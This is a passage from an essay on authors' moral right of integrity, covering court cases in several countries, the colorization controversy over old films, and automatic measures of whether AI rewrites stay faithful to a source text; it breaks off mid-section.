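The United Kingdom's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* protects authors against "derogatory treatment", where treatment means an addition, deletion, alteration or adaptation. The definition excludes translations of literary and dramatic works, so a British author has no claim under this heading against a translation that misrepresents her. The Act also excludes work made for reporting current events, and contributions to newspapers, magazines and encyclopedias, all areas where editors cut most.

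British judges also want evidence of harm. In the High Court's *Confetti Records v Warner Music UK Ltd* (2003), the composer of a dance track complained that rappers had added lyrics about violence and drugs. The judge could not understand the slang, said he would need an expert to interpret it, and found no evidence that the rap had damaged the composer's honor or reputation. Humphreys' *Deal memo is not a contract* reports that he applied the rule that distortion or mutilation alone creates no claim.

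#### Japan and India

Japanese law comes closest to letting the author decide what counts as distortion. Article 20 of its Copyright Act covers any change made against the author's will, even if it doesn't harm the author's reputation. In 1991 the Tokyo High Court applied this to a student's competition essay that Hosei University had published. Editors had altered the phonetic endings of some words, deleted commas, turned raised dots into commas and removed line breaks. The court held that these changes infringed the student's right. The law excuses unavoidable changes and has an exception for school textbooks, but the court saw no comparable need to standardize a university essay.

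Consent and custom limit this rule in Japan, which would otherwise make copyediting very difficult. In 1998 the same court rejected the claim of a poet whose haiku had been corrected by the selector for a magazine column, because people who submit haiku to such columns customarily accept correction.

India has applied both readings of Article 6bis at different times. When the Hindi novelist Mannu Bhandari sued over *Samay Ki Dhara*, a film of her novel *Aap Ka Bunty*, section 57 of the Indian act let authors restrain any distortion, mutilation or modification of their work. They had to show harm to reputation only for other actions. Bhandari had authorized the film by contract, but the Delhi High Court held in 1986 that such contracts are subject to section 57. A producer may therefore make changes, but not ones that turn the film into an entirely new version of the novel. The two sides had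 already settled, but asked for a judgment because no higher Indian court had clarified the law. Parliament narrowed the section in 1994, and Indian authors now have to show that a distortion would harm their honor or reputation.

### One abridgment in three courts

In a hypothetical case, a ferry pilot publishes a 300-page memoir about an accident. Most of it describes how she got her passengers off the sinking boat, but in chapter nine she admits she ignored a warning an hour earlier. Her contract allows an abridged edition and doesn't specify the cuts. The publisher cuts the book to 180 pages, dropping chapter nine, and every remaining sentence is hers. Reviewers call her a hero. She is appalled, because she wrote the book as a confession.

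In Canada, the author would probably lose. Her distress is real and the cut is plainly a modification, but the reviews are evidence that her reputation has improved. Her best chance would be to call a witness who could persuade the judge that the abridgment harms her honor, perhaps because readers who learn of the missing chapter will think she hid it.

A French court wouldn't ask about reviews. She would argue that chapter nine gives the rescue its meaning, much as the Paris judges argued about the nuns' deaths. This should work better for her than it did for Poulenc's heirs, since guilt is gone from the book even as a theme. The publisher's appeal to free expression is also weaker than Tcherniakov's, because the publisher presents the result as her memoir and has added nothing of its own.

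In Japan, the dispute would be about what she consented to. She agreed that some pages could be cut, and the publisher would say that this covers any reasonable selection. She would answer that she never agreed to cutting the confession and that nothing made this cut unavoidable. She has a good case, though the contract makes it less certain than the student's.

Now suppose that the publisher restores chapter nine but standardizes her punctuation and replaces her nautical slang. Her claim would fail in Canada. In France it would be arguable if the slang is part of her style, and in Japan she might well win, given the Hosei case. A test based on the author's will covers distortions that flatter her but change what she meant to say, which a reputation test misses, but it also covers changes that most readers would never notice.

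### The United States, waivers and work made for hire

The pilot would be unlikely to win in an American court unless her contract protected her. Congress created a right of integrity in the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, but only for paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some exhibition photographs, in single copies or signed and numbered editions of no more than 200. The Act does not cover books, newspapers or films. Pogácsás reports that scholars generally think American law falls below the Berne minimum.

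Writers have had to rely on other laws. Phyllis Chesler sued over a paperback of *Women and Madness* that its publisher had altered without her approval. In *Chesler v. Avon* (1973), a New York court let the paperback be sold but required the publisher to tell buyers about the changes. Monty Python sued in *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976) after ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute special to make room for commercials and remove jokes it considered offensive. In one sketch, a father sorts words into "woody" and "tinny" ones, moves on to words with sexual overtones, and gets a bucket of water over his head. ABC removed the middle, so he was dry in one shot and soaked in the next with no explanation.

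The appeals court sided with Monty Python. It found that ABC had probably infringed the copyright in the scripts, because the writers had licensed the BBC to make only minor changes and the BBC couldn't give ABC broader permission than it had. It also found that ABC had probably violated the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, by misrepresenting the origin of the mangled version when it broadcast it as Monty Python's work.

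One judge thought that a label telling viewers ABC had edited the program would solve the trademark problem. The majority doubted that a few words could undo the impression a broadcast makes, and noted that people who tuned in late would miss them. Both views may be right for different media, since a notice on a paperback's cover stays with the book.

The Supreme Court narrowed the trademark claim available to authors in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had repackaged an old Fox documentary series and sold it as its own product. The Court held that the "origin" of goods under the Lanham Act means the maker of the physical article, such as the videotape, not the author of the content. Authors may still be able to claim false advertising. *Gilliam*'s copyright ground also survives, but it helps only authors who have kept the copyright in the underlying text and granted a limited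 license.

Writers who have the right of integrity can often sign it away. Canada and the United Kingdom let authors waive moral rights, and publishers can routinely ask for a waiver in their standard forms. *The Moral Dilemma of France's Moral Rights* (Weiss, 2026) explains that French authors can't transfer theirs during their lifetime. WIPO says such rules protect "the author against himself". They are meant for authors like Raymond Carver, who gave way to an editor he depended on. They don't always succeed. Hungarian law forbids waivers, but Pogácsás observes that an author can promise by contract not to enforce the right, which has the same effect.

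Some employees may have no right of integrity to waive. Under the American doctrine of work made for hire, an employer is the legal author of what employees write as part of their jobs, and the commissioning party is the legal author of some commissioned work. A staff reporter is therefore not the legal author of her own articles. Japan has a similar rule for work that an employer publishes under its own name. British employees remain the authors, but under the 1988 Act they generally can't object to changes that the employer authorizes unless the work has carried their name, and even then a sufficient disclaimer defeats the claim. In France the employee usually keeps the right.

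### The case against the right

The usual justification for the right of integrity is underdeveloped. Simon (2025), in *Copyright's Missing Personality*, breaks it into four steps: authors have a personality, they invest it in a work by creating it, this produces a special bond between author and work, and the bond deserves legal protection. He argues that nobody in the tradition has clearly said what personality is or explained why, even if it does enter a work, the author's interest should prevail over everyone else's. He acknowledges the limitation of having read only sources available in English, which matters for a doctrine with French and German roots. He suggests starting instead from interests the law already protects, mainly reputation, although he thinks defamation and trademark law would need considerable adaptation to fit authors.

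Authors objected to distortion long before they had this theory. In a passage that Pogácsás quotes, Luther complained that he could have put up with unauthorized reprints if the printers hadn't been so hasty and careless that he hardly recognized his own books. One reason to object to such a reprint is that readers will take the printers' words for the author's. This reason doesn't depend on a theory of personality, and it applies even when the change doesn't harm the author's reputation. For example, readers of the pilot's abridged memoir may admire her for telling her story without admitting fault, but they are wrong to believe that she told it that way.

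Companies that buy the rights to a novel complain that it is hard to know what they may do with them. If the author's veto depends on a court's view of the novel's spirit, the purchase is riskier and presumably cheaper, so authors as a group may receive lower advances. Pogácsás notes that common-law countries see a strong right of integrity as an unpredictable limit on commerce. A contract that names the permitted changes removes much of the uncertainty, and the author at least knows what she is giving up. Such contracts work less well for films, where dozens of contributors could each object, so German law lets them challenge only gross distortions.

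Later artists need freedom to change what they inherit. Simon cites the legal scholar Amy Adler, who argues that moral rights obstruct the art they are supposed to protect, and the DVD ban in the Poulenc case is an example. But a production doesn't replace the opera, because anyone can still buy the score or see a production that includes the guillotine. The author's claim is stronger when the altered version displaces the original, as a school anthology may do for pupils who will never see the novel, or when nobody tells readers that it differs.

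The public has an interest both in altering works for private use and in being able to get them intact. In the early 2000s a Utah company, CleanFlicks, sold Hollywood films from which it had removed sex, violence and swearing. The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan welcomed the idea of people making their own artistic decisions at home. A federal judge ruled against the company in 2006, but in 2005 Congress had allowed software that skips scenes during private viewing, provided it makes no permanent edited copy. This division is sensible because a family that skips a scene knows it has done so, and the next buyer still gets the whole film.

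The right is hardest to justify when heirs hold it. Article 6bis requires most countries to protect it for as long as the economic rights last, and in France it never ends. An heir may know no more about the author's intentions than a scholar does, and may have money or family pride at stake. After her death, the author can't be hurt or change her mind, and clearly labeling the new version as altered would remove most of the risk that readers will mistake it for hers.

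## The colorization debate

When companies began using computers to colorize black-and-white films in the 1980s, American directors had no right of integrity to invoke. They made moral arguments instead, in newspapers and before Congress, and the films' owners responded there. Most of the arguments on both sides have counterparts in disputes about AI rewriting.

### How technicians chose the colors

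Colorization Inc., which belonged to Hal Roach Studios, and its competitor Color Systems Technology did most of the colorization. Landau (1989) quotes both firms on their methods in *The Colorization of Black-and-White Motion Pictures*. Technicians copied a film to videotape and divided it into scenes. Researchers searched studio stills, production notes and old movie magazines for the real colors of costumes, sets, hair and eyes. An art director then picked the colors for one "key frame" in each scene, and a computer applied them to the other frames (McNally, *Congressional Limits on Technological Alterations to Film*).

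The black-and-white picture limited the choice of colors but rarely determined it. Objects that look equally dark in gray must get equally dark colors, but a dark red and a dark green can look the same in gray. Wilson Markle of Colorization Inc. conceded that nobody could work out the real colors from the shades of gray, so his staff relied on their "artistic sense".

The colors used on set could also be wrong for a colorized film. According to HeinOnline, Alfred Hitchcock used chocolate syrup as blood for the murder in *Psycho* (1960) because it photographed better in black and white. A colorist who matched the syrup would give the film brown blood, and one who painted it red would be guessing at what Hitchcock wanted people to imagine. Chatbots guess similarly when someone asks them to make a plain text more vivid. "She left early" might become "She slipped out before dessert, close to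 tears", though the author never mentioned dessert or tears.

### Turner, Congress and the Copyright Office

In 1986 the media owner Ted Turner paid more than $1.2 billion for MGM's library of 3,650 films and announced plans to color some of them, including *Casablanca* and *The Maltese Falcon*. That October he told reporters that he owned the films and could do whatever he wanted with them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Turner Defends Move to Colorize Films*. He wanted to color them because black-and-white movies brought in lower advertising rates on television.

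On May 12, 1987, a Senate subcommittee under Patrick Leahy heard arguments for and against colorizing films (Los Angeles Times, *Colorization Gets a Senate Hearing*). The directors Woody Allen and Sydney Pollack spoke against it, and Ginger Rogers said her colorized films made her feel "painted up like a birthday cake". Roger Mayer, president of Turner Entertainment, defended the company's plan to color 100 films. The next day Representative Richard Gephardt introduced a bill that would have required the consent of a film's director and screenwriter to any material alteration, but it never passed.

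In June 1987 the Copyright Office decided to register some colorized films as derivative works, the legal category that also includes translations and film versions of novels. Registration required that people, not just the computer, select numerous colors from a large inventory and that the result change the film's overall appearance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling on Colorizing a Blow to Directors*, the new copyright covered only the added color and did not change the status of the black-and-white film.

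Only a change that is more than trivial earns a copyright, so the Directors Guild told the Copyright Office that colorization was a "trivial variation" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Critics of the process were meanwhile calling it the defacement of great art. Both claims can be true, because a change can require little creativity and still do a lot of damage, as deleting the word "not" from an essay can.

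Congress settled for requiring labels on some altered films. Schwartz's *The National Film Preservation Act of 1988* traces the law from a draft that would have forced owners to give every colorized film a new title. That requirement was gone by the time President Reagan signed the law in September 1988. The Act set up a board to choose up to 25 important films a year for a National Film Registry. Anyone who showed a materially altered version of a registered film had to attach a notice that the film had been altered without its creators' participation. McNally explains that only the government could enforce this rule and that the artists gained no say over the changes.

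The Act exempted the usual preparation of films for broadcast, such as inserting commercials. Proposed guidelines also exempted the removal of nudity, profanity and explicit violence. A broadcaster might therefore have had to label colorization, which every viewer could see, but not cuts that few would notice. Congress repealed the Act in 1992 (U.S. Code, *Secs. 178 to 178l*, 1996), though the registry continues under later laws.

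Turner Entertainment did not colorize *Citizen Kane* because Orson Welles had a stronger contract for it than for *The Magnificent Ambersons*. The company found that the contract could be read to prohibit coloring the film without his estate's permission. Mayer thought the company might still win in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First Off*, but he dropped the plan. A director with less bargaining power than Welles might not have had such a contract.

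### *Huston v. Turner*

John Huston, who directed *The Maltese Falcon* and *The Asphalt Jungle*, opposed colorization until his death in 1987. He said he had chosen black and white for *The Maltese Falcon* the way a sculptor chooses clay, bronze or marble. The French channel La Cinq nevertheless scheduled Turner's color version of *The Asphalt Jungle* for June 26, 1988. It offered to show the original later that evening and host a debate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The uncolorized truth* (1988). Huston's children and his co-writer, Ben Maddow, sued.

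A Paris judge stopped the broadcast two days before it was due. His order is quoted in a French minister's reply to a parliamentary question, the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 154*. The judge said a full trial should consider the serious question of whether color damages a black-and-white film, and he granted the ban because showing the film before then might cause irreparable harm. The appeals court confirmed the order the next day. It thought the heirs could properly argue that adding colors to a film conceived in black and white alters the work.

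The heirs also won the first full judgment, in November 1988. The court ruled that Turner's company might own the film but that nobody could claim the company had directed it, as Deseret News' *From Hollywood Directors Hail French Ruling on Colorization* (1988) reported. Turner appealed with a strong argument, since Huston's contract, according to Quimbee's *Huston v. Société Turner Entertainment*, had given the studio all his copyrights and disclaimed any authorship or moral rights. The appeals court applied American law and decided against the heirs.

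The case then reached the Cour de cassation, which ruled on May 28, 1991. *Authors and Exploitations in International Private Law* explains that the central question was whether Huston's side could invoke the right of integrity at all. The film's author was its producer under the American doctrine of work made for hire, but Huston and Maddow under French law. The judges held that French law protects a work's integrity wherever the work first appeared, and that the person who creates a work holds this right by creating it. They sent the case to another appeals court, in Versailles, without deciding whether color had distorted the film.

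The court in Versailles ruled on that question on December 19, 1994. Turner argued that coloring was an adaptation and left the original intact. According to dandi.media, a law firm's site, the court found that the company had modified the existing film by adding an element foreign to its creator's aesthetic conception. Color film was available in 1950, so Huston had deliberately chosen black and white. Coloring the film without permission therefore violated his rights, even if some of the public preferred the result. The heirs received 600,000 francs.

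An Italian court reasoned similarly in 2005 about Fred Zinnemann's *The Seventh Cross* (1944). Zinnemann had chosen black and white although Technicolor existed, and he protested when an Italian network showed a colorized version in 1996. The network showed it again four months after he died. The court ordered the network to pay damages and destroy its colorized copies. Both directors had publicly defended their choices, which made these cases easier than one about a director who left no opinion.

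### The original survives

The philosopher James O. Young defended colorization in a 1988 article by distinguishing works that exist as one object, such as paintings, from works that exist in many copies, such as novels and films. Young argued that if he bought Leonardo's portrait of Ginevra de' Benci and drew a moustache on it, he would do wrong even if the moustache improved the painting, but that drawing one on a reproduction would harm nothing. He likened colorization to drawing on the reproduction because it leaves the master print and every existing copy unchanged. *The Questionable Morality of Colourising Movies*, a student essay by Lodto, summarizes the exchange that followed Young's article.

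The owners also told the Senate that coloring helped old films survive, because it led them to restore films that might otherwise have stayed in storage. The Copyright Office proposed that companies registering a color version deposit a black-and-white print with it.

Lodto objects that audiences see a showing of the film, not the stored copy, and the showing has changed. This is a good reply when only the altered version is available, but it is weaker when viewers can easily choose the original. La Cinq had at least proposed to show both.

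Turner undermined the defense in 1986 when he told reporters that once people started watching the colored *Casablanca*, "they won't bother with the original." Critics feared that owners would keep the originals out of circulation to protect sales of the colored versions. This didn't happen with *Casablanca*. Van Camp (2004) found in *Colorization Revisited* that the color version was no longer on sale and that the DVD was in black and white. So Young's premise held for the film at the center of the dispute, but only because a distributor kept selling the original.

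In his Senate statement, which The New York Review of Books published, Allen rejected even the argument that viewers could turn off the color on their sets. He answered that the man who made the film wanted no one at all to see it in color. That position gives directors too much power. On the same principle, a novelist could forbid someone to read a simplified version at home with the original next to it. The better objection to altered versions is that people may see them without knowing they are altered or without having a choice.

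That objection applies more strongly to text. Most people who see *The Maltese Falcon* in color can tell that it looks odd or learn from any old still that it was black and white, and turning down the color mostly restores the original picture. A reader can't see that an author's "may cause" has become "causes", and no screen setting will bring back the original wording.

In 2021 VICE Asia published the artist Matt Loughrey's colorized prison portraits of people the Khmer Rouge had murdered in Cambodia. Lady Science's *The Problem With Colorizing Historic Photographs* describes how he also altered faces so that the victims seemed to smile. The color showed that the pictures had been edited, but nothing in them showed that the smiles were false. Relatives and photojournalists noticed, presumably because some of them knew the originals, but few texts have readers who know them that well.

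Less visible changes to films caused less outrage. Broadcasters cropped widescreen pictures for square televisions and sped films up by a few percent to fit a time slot, which viewers barely noticed. Turner asked why nobody made a fuss about stations cutting 20 minutes or more from a movie, which he thought made far more difference than color. Allen complained about such cuts in his Senate statement, but they never became a national scandal.

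E-book sellers can change even copies that readers have already bought. In February 2023 it emerged that Puffin, Roald Dahl's British publisher, had made hundreds of changes to his children's books to remove language that might offend. For example, Puffin changed the description of Augustus Gloop from "fat" to "enormous", and added a sentence to a passage about witches' wigs to assure readers that there is nothing wrong with wearing one. After protests, Puffin promised to keep the older texts in print alongside the new ones, but some people who already owned the e-books found that the edited text had replaced the original.

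People made those edits, with no sign that AI was involved. But they show the limits of Young's distinction, because the existence of other copies doesn't help a reader whose own copy has changed. In 1988 The Christian Science Monitor had treated it as obvious that publishers wouldn't rewrite books just because they had acquired the copyrights.

### The owner paid for it

Mayer told the senators that Turner had bought the films "fair and square". He said the studios had paid everyone who worked on them, usually handsomely, and no one had returned a salary when a film flopped. He thought it unfair for people who had been paid without taking any risk to accuse an investor of greed.

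The directors were demanding a veto, and this argument would be convincing only against a demand for a share of the profits. Pollack said it was morally unacceptable to alter the product of someone's creative life without permission. That objection would be the same if Turner had given the profits to charity. Elliot Silverstein of the Directors Guild later said that colorization itself had never been the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorization Debate Takes On a New Hue*. The directors opposed colorizing films without the film makers' permission.

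Allen conceded part of Mayer's case. If a producer insists on color before shooting and the director gives in, he said, "a deal's a deal." But he objected to coloring a film that had existed in black and white for years. This distinction is reasonable because only a director who knows beforehand that the film will be in color can light it for color or turn the job down.

An owner could answer that a broad contract is meant to cover unforeseen uses. Television and home video were also new, and directors didn't ask for a veto over every cassette release. But coloring changes the film itself, not just how it is delivered, so an old contract is weaker evidence that the director agreed to it, whatever the contract's legal effect. The same applies to a 1995 book contract that allows "editorial changes" if the publisher now wants to use a chatbot to edit the book.

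Ownership also can't justify changes made by people who don't own the work. More than 17,000 black-and-white films had already entered the public domain by 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times, and anyone with the equipment could color them. Many AI transformations are also made by people or companies that don't own the original. Someone who pastes a magazine article into a chatbot has paid at most for a subscription, and Google didn't buy the news stories whose headlines it rewrote.

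If the requester owns the text, that may settle whether it can publish a changed version, but not whether it can pass off the new sentences as the writer's.

### Audiences want it

The companies had figures to support colorization. Mayer testified that five times as many people had seen the color version of *The Maltese Falcon* in six months as had seen the original in ten years. The colorized *It's a Wonderful Life* grossed more than $2 million in its first year, according to HeinOnline. Rob Word of Hal Roach Studios said there wasn't really a market for black-and-white films on television or video any more. If he was right, the choice was often between showing a classic in color and not showing it at all.

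Mayer's comparison can't show how much of the increase came from color, because he compared a heavily publicized new release with old reruns. He also had an interest in the answer. McNally reports that television programmers, who had less at stake, saw ratings rise at first and then in some cases return to their earlier level, apparently because the novelty wore off. Coloring cost roughly $350,000 a film, so it needed a lasting audience. Turner eventually stopped, which Van Camp attributes mainly to economics.

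Allen also objected on principle, saying that if the public could demand alterations to suit its taste, someone would have changed Picasso's work years ago. Buddy Young of Color Systems Technology called the directors elitist for imposing their views on millions of Americans. Allen did sound elitist when he described audiences raised on "mindless television" and proposed to cultivate them. But the public's enjoyment of a colored film doesn't show that the director's wishes don't matter.

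Changing a text is easier to justify when readers need the change than when they merely prefer it. Nearly everyone who can watch *Casablanca* in color can also watch it in black and white, but someone who reads only Polish can't read an English essay, and a person with a severe reading difficulty may manage only a simplified version. Their need is a strong reason to translate or simplify the essay, but not to make its claims bolder than the author's, because a Polish reader doesn't need bolder claims to be able to read it.

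Summaries fall in between. A busy doctor may never read a 40-page study but will read a paragraph about it. An accurate paragraph helps her, but one that persuades her a drug works when the study found only a hint that it might leaves her worse off than reading nothing. The colorizers' audience figures counted how many people watched but couldn't show what they took from the films.

### The director had no choice of color

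Some directors shot in black and white because the studio wouldn't pay for color, and a colorist could claim to be giving such a film what its director would have wanted. That claim doesn't apply to *The Asphalt Jungle* or *The Seventh Cross*, whose directors could have used color, or to Allen's *Manhattan*. Allen told the Senate that he had fought for the privilege of using black and white. He said that color would have destroyed the nostalgia in *Manhattan*, and that *Annie Hall* would have turned grim without color.

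Adding color to a film lit for black and white doesn't produce the film the director would have shot with a bigger budget. Frank Capra wrote to the Library of Congress that he had chosen black and white for *It's a Wonderful Life*, and that the lighting, makeup, camera and laboratory work were all geared to it. A director who had no choice of film stock might still have made all the other decisions to suit black and white. Pollack made the point more generally when he said that black-and-white photography is not color photography with the color removed.

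The argument is weaker still for most writing. A director in 1935 might have been unable to get color film, but a writer who wrote "I wouldn't bet my house on it" could just as easily have written "this is not conclusive". Unless there is evidence of a slip, an editor should assume that the writer preferred the phrase on the page, or at least was content with it.

There are exceptions. A scientist who writes in her third language may have used a flat phrase because she didn't know a better one. A journalist may have dropped a qualification to fit 600 words, and a novelist under censorship may have replaced a minister with a schoolteacher. An AI system could offer each of them what the constraint kept out. But they may also have adapted to the constraint, as Capra's crew adapted to gray. The novelist, for example, may have built the whole plot around the schoolteacher. The editor can ask the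 writer or, if the writer is dead, look for evidence such as an earlier draft with the minister in it.

### Adaptation is normal in art

Leahy asked the directors how adding color to a film differs from changing a book to adapt it for the screen. It was a good question, since the directors had built their careers partly on changing other people's stories. The same objection came up again in 2002, when the Directors Guild fought the film-cleaning company CleanFlicks. A critic quoted by Caslon called the directors hypocrites who would change every part of a book to make a movie.

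Pollack answered that such a movie is a completely new work and states clearly that it is adapted from the book. A colorized *Maltese Falcon* arguably met neither condition. It had the same shots, performances and title, and the opening credits still named Huston as the director.

Philosophers argued mostly about whether a colorized film is a new film. Flo Leibowitz thought it is the old film with different visual information, which its maker never intended. She built on a claim by Jerrold Levinson, the philosopher behind hypothetical intentionalism, that changing a film's mood interferes with what its maker built it to express. On their view, the colorist interferes with the director's expression rather than expressing something of his own.

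In a second article, from 1992, Young conceded that coloring can dramatically alter a film's mood and that the result may no longer convey the original expression, but he denied that this makes coloring wrong. Musicians rearrange old pieces for modern instruments, sometimes changing so little that everyone regards the result as the same piece, and nobody finds that immoral. There is a long-standing consensus that one artist may work from another's material.

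Lodto replies that the consensus has limits. When an American record company offered a prize in 1928 for completing Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony, musicians protested and the company gave up the idea. This counterexample isn't very strong, because composers completed other people's unfinished works both before and after 1928. Lodto's better argument is about the medium. A score needs performers, and its composer expects them to interpret it, as a pianist does when playing Bach on a modern piano. A film already contains the performance, so a colorist is altering a recording.

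The U.S. Copyright Office classed some colorized films as derivative works, while the Versailles court denied that coloring was an adaptation. The Copyright Office asked whether the colorist had added enough to own the additions, and the French judges asked whether the colorist had respected the original film. The two rulings don't quite contradict each other, because the same changes can meet the first standard but not the second.

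Adaptation is just as normal in writing. People turn novels into plays, reports into speeches and speeches into jokes, and AI systems can help with all of these. Pollack's conditions work well here. If a chatbot turns an essay against zoos into a dialogue between two giraffes, no reader will think the essayist wrote the giraffes' lines. The risk of misattribution is greatest when the result has the same form, title and byline as the source text, as most AI edits do. The 1988 draft bill would have addressed this by requiring a new title, but Congress dropped that simple remedy.

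Levinson and Leibowitz's point about mood also applies to rewrites, which can change an essay's mood as color affects a film's. But color doesn't make a statement, while a rewrite can also add or remove a claim, for which people may then praise or blame the author. Young could accept all the changes of mood and still have reason to object to the changed claims.

### Van Camp's four principles

The philosopher Julie Van Camp found none of these arguments decisive. She had sorted them into claims about the rights of artists, of audiences and of the works themselves, and she thought the last especially strange because objects have no rights. In 1995 she proposed looking instead at the conventions that have grown up within each art form, and at what an altered work leads people to believe about the artist's skill. She restated her four principles in 2004:

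1. If the artist is alive and can explain her intentions and preferences, people are more likely to feel obliged to defer to them.
2. If the artist is dead, a change is more objectionable when she knew about the alternative technique, or could reasonably have anticipated it, because she can then be presumed to have decided against it.
3. A change that someone else makes without the artist's permission is more objectionable than one the artist makes herself.
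4. A change is more objectionable when nobody clearly identifies it and a new audience takes the modified work for the original.

They are considerations to weigh rather than strict rules, and the third has an exception. George Balanchine changed the ending of his ballet *The Four Temperaments* about thirty years after making it, but the Pacific Northwest Ballet preferred the first ending and kept performing it. Charlie Chaplin's silent film *The Kid* fits the principle. In 1959 Chaplin got a Paris court to stop a version with music added by someone else, and in the 1970s he released one with his own music.

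The heirs have a clear case over *The Asphalt Jungle*. Huston objected while he was alive, could have used color, and never gave permission. Only the fourth principle favors Turner, because La Cinq had offered to show the original the same night. Van Camp also applies this principle to a 2004 dispute over the Three Stooges, whose films Sony released on DVDs containing both color and black-and-white versions. The director Sam Raimi objected that only a film's director has the right to make such a change. Van Camp thinks that including the original largely answered his objection, because viewers could still judge the work fairly.

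The first and third principles apply to rewritten text without much adjustment. Dahl had revised *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* himself in the 1970s, after critics objected to his portrayal of the Oompa-Loompas as African pygmies. In a conversation recorded in 1982, he said that he had warned his publishers not to change so much as a comma. The 2023 edits were in the spirit of his own revision and directly against his stated wishes, and Van Camp's principles count the second fact more heavily. (A defender of the edits could say that children's books are a special case, because the readers can't easily put old attitudes in context.)

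The second principle is stricter for writing than for film, since other words are nearly always available. But it gives little protection against changes an author couldn't have foreseen. Nobody who died before about 2020 could have anticipated that a machine would summarize her book in a paragraph for millions of people, so under this principle we can't infer anything from her silence. For such changes, an editor has to rely on the other three principles.

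Edited text needs a more detailed label than a colorized film does. A viewer who sees "colorized" knows almost exactly what changed, while "edited with AI" could mean anything from two commas to a new conclusion. Puffin's revised books contained a notice that the publisher regularly reviews the language so that everyone can continue to enjoy the books, but a parent who read it wouldn't have learned which sentences Dahl wrote. The equivalent of Sony's DVD would be to supply the original text next to the new one, or at least a link to it.

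Van Camp's reason for the principles is also too narrow. She cares about changes because a work is evidence of its maker's skill, and AI polishing can mislead people about that, for instance in a job application. But an essay or a scientific paper is also evidence of what its author believes. A clumsy writer may be grateful for better prose, but she has a serious complaint if it commits her to a view she doesn't hold.

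The dispute over altering old films resumed in August 2025, when an AI-extended version of *The Wizard of Oz* (1939) opened at the Sphere in Las Vegas, where the screen curves over and around the audience. The film comes from the MGM library that Turner bought in 1986. Engineers used AI to sharpen the picture, generate scenery beyond the edges of the original frame and fill in characters who had been standing outside it. The producers also cut the film from 102 minutes to about 75.

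The project does fairly well under Van Camp's principles. The director, Victor Fleming, died in 1949 and could hardly have anticipated it, and the original is easy to find. Nobody could ask his permission, which counts somewhat against the project. Hardly anyone will mistake a show on a giant wraparound screen for the 1939 film. But audiences can't tell by watching which of a character's movements an actor performed and which the software supplied, just as readers can't tell from an edited text which words the author wrote.

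## Measuring faithfulness to a source

An author can compare an edited text with the source line by line, but nobody will do that for every text that AI systems transform, so researchers and companies mostly rely on automatic scores. A good measure of faithfulness gives a worse score when an edit changes what the author meant, and the same score when it changes only the wording. Most common measures fail at least one of these requirements.

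An invented opinion paragraph shows where they go wrong:

> The new cycle lane has probably made Mill Street safer. It did cost the market some customers. The council, with its usual haste, took nine years to paint it. I voted against it, and I was wrong.

It contains a hedge ("probably"), a concession about the market, an ironic remark about the council and a first-person admission. Suppose that three systems edit it. One makes a light edit that deletes only the hedge:

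> The new cycle lane has made Mill Street safer. It did cost the market some customers. The council, with its usual haste, took nine years to paint it. I voted against it, and I was wrong.

Another produces a fluent paraphrase that reverses the author's stance, the position she takes on the lane:

> The new cycle lane has probably left Mill Street no safer. It also cost the market some customers. The council, as slow as ever, took nine years to paint it. I voted against it, and I was right.

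The last output is clumsy but keeps everything she meant:

> Mill Street is safer, probably thanks to the new cycle lane. The market lost some customers because of it. The council, quick as always, took nine years to paint it. I voted against it, and that was a mistake.

The clumsy version preserves the author's meaning best, the light edit comes second, and the reversal is far behind. If she had to sign one of them, though, she might well choose the light edit and put "probably" back.

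### Counting changed words

Word-level edit distance is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A program finds it by filling in a grid. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the first *i* words of the source and the first *j* words of the output, then

*d*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *d*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *d*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *d*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* }

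The first option deletes a source word and the second inserts an output word. The third pairs the two words, with a penalty *c* of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

The cycle-lane paragraph has 37 words. Counting sentence by sentence and ignoring punctuation and capitals, the light edit has a distance of 1. The reversal has a distance of 8: "made" becomes "left", "no" is new, "did" becomes "also", the four words "with its usual haste" become "as slow as ever", and "wrong" becomes "right". The clumsy version needs 34 changes (10, 6, 12 and 6 for its four sentences) because it moves nearly everything. Edit distance therefore ranks the clumsy version last, although it is the most faithful, and far behind the reversal, which makes the author an opponent of the lane.

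That makes it a bad measure of meaning, but a good way to check whether a proofreader left the author's words alone. It can test Shillingsburg's "intention to do", but not Hancher's "active intention", which is what the author meant by her words.

Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores word order and compares how often each word occurs. Let *P*(*w*) be the share of the source that consists of the word *w*, let *Q*(*w*) be its share of the output, and let *M*(*w*) be the average of the two. Then

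JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log₂[*P*(*w*) / *M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂[*Q*(*w*) / *M*(*w*)]

The result is 0 when both texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they share no words. The light edit scores 0.01, the reversal 0.20 and the clumsy version 0.35, so this measure also wrongly ranks the reversal as closer to the source than the clumsy version. Because it ignores word order, it also gives a 0 to an edit that turns "I was wrong and the council was right" into "I was right and the council was wrong".

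Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, put the divergence to better use. They took student essays from 2021 that the students had revised themselves, and asked language models to revise the same first drafts. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, which shows how much new vocabulary is normal when people revise this kind of essay. A model that scores far higher is replacing the author's vocabulary, which is a good reason to worry about her voice but is not by itself evidence that her argument has changed.

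Some measures count specific details that are lost in a rewrite. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports the share of numerals and capitalized terms that reappeared in 91,953 AI-rewritten abstracts, and some of both had disappeared. These checks take little effort and are worth running, but a text can pass them and still be unfaithful. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), none of 28 AI rewrites of whole scientific papers passed the checks for preserved content. The failures included changed hedges, changed claims to novelty, and confusion between what the scientists had planned and what they had achieved, none of which would be caught by counting numerals.

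### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual score for two lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

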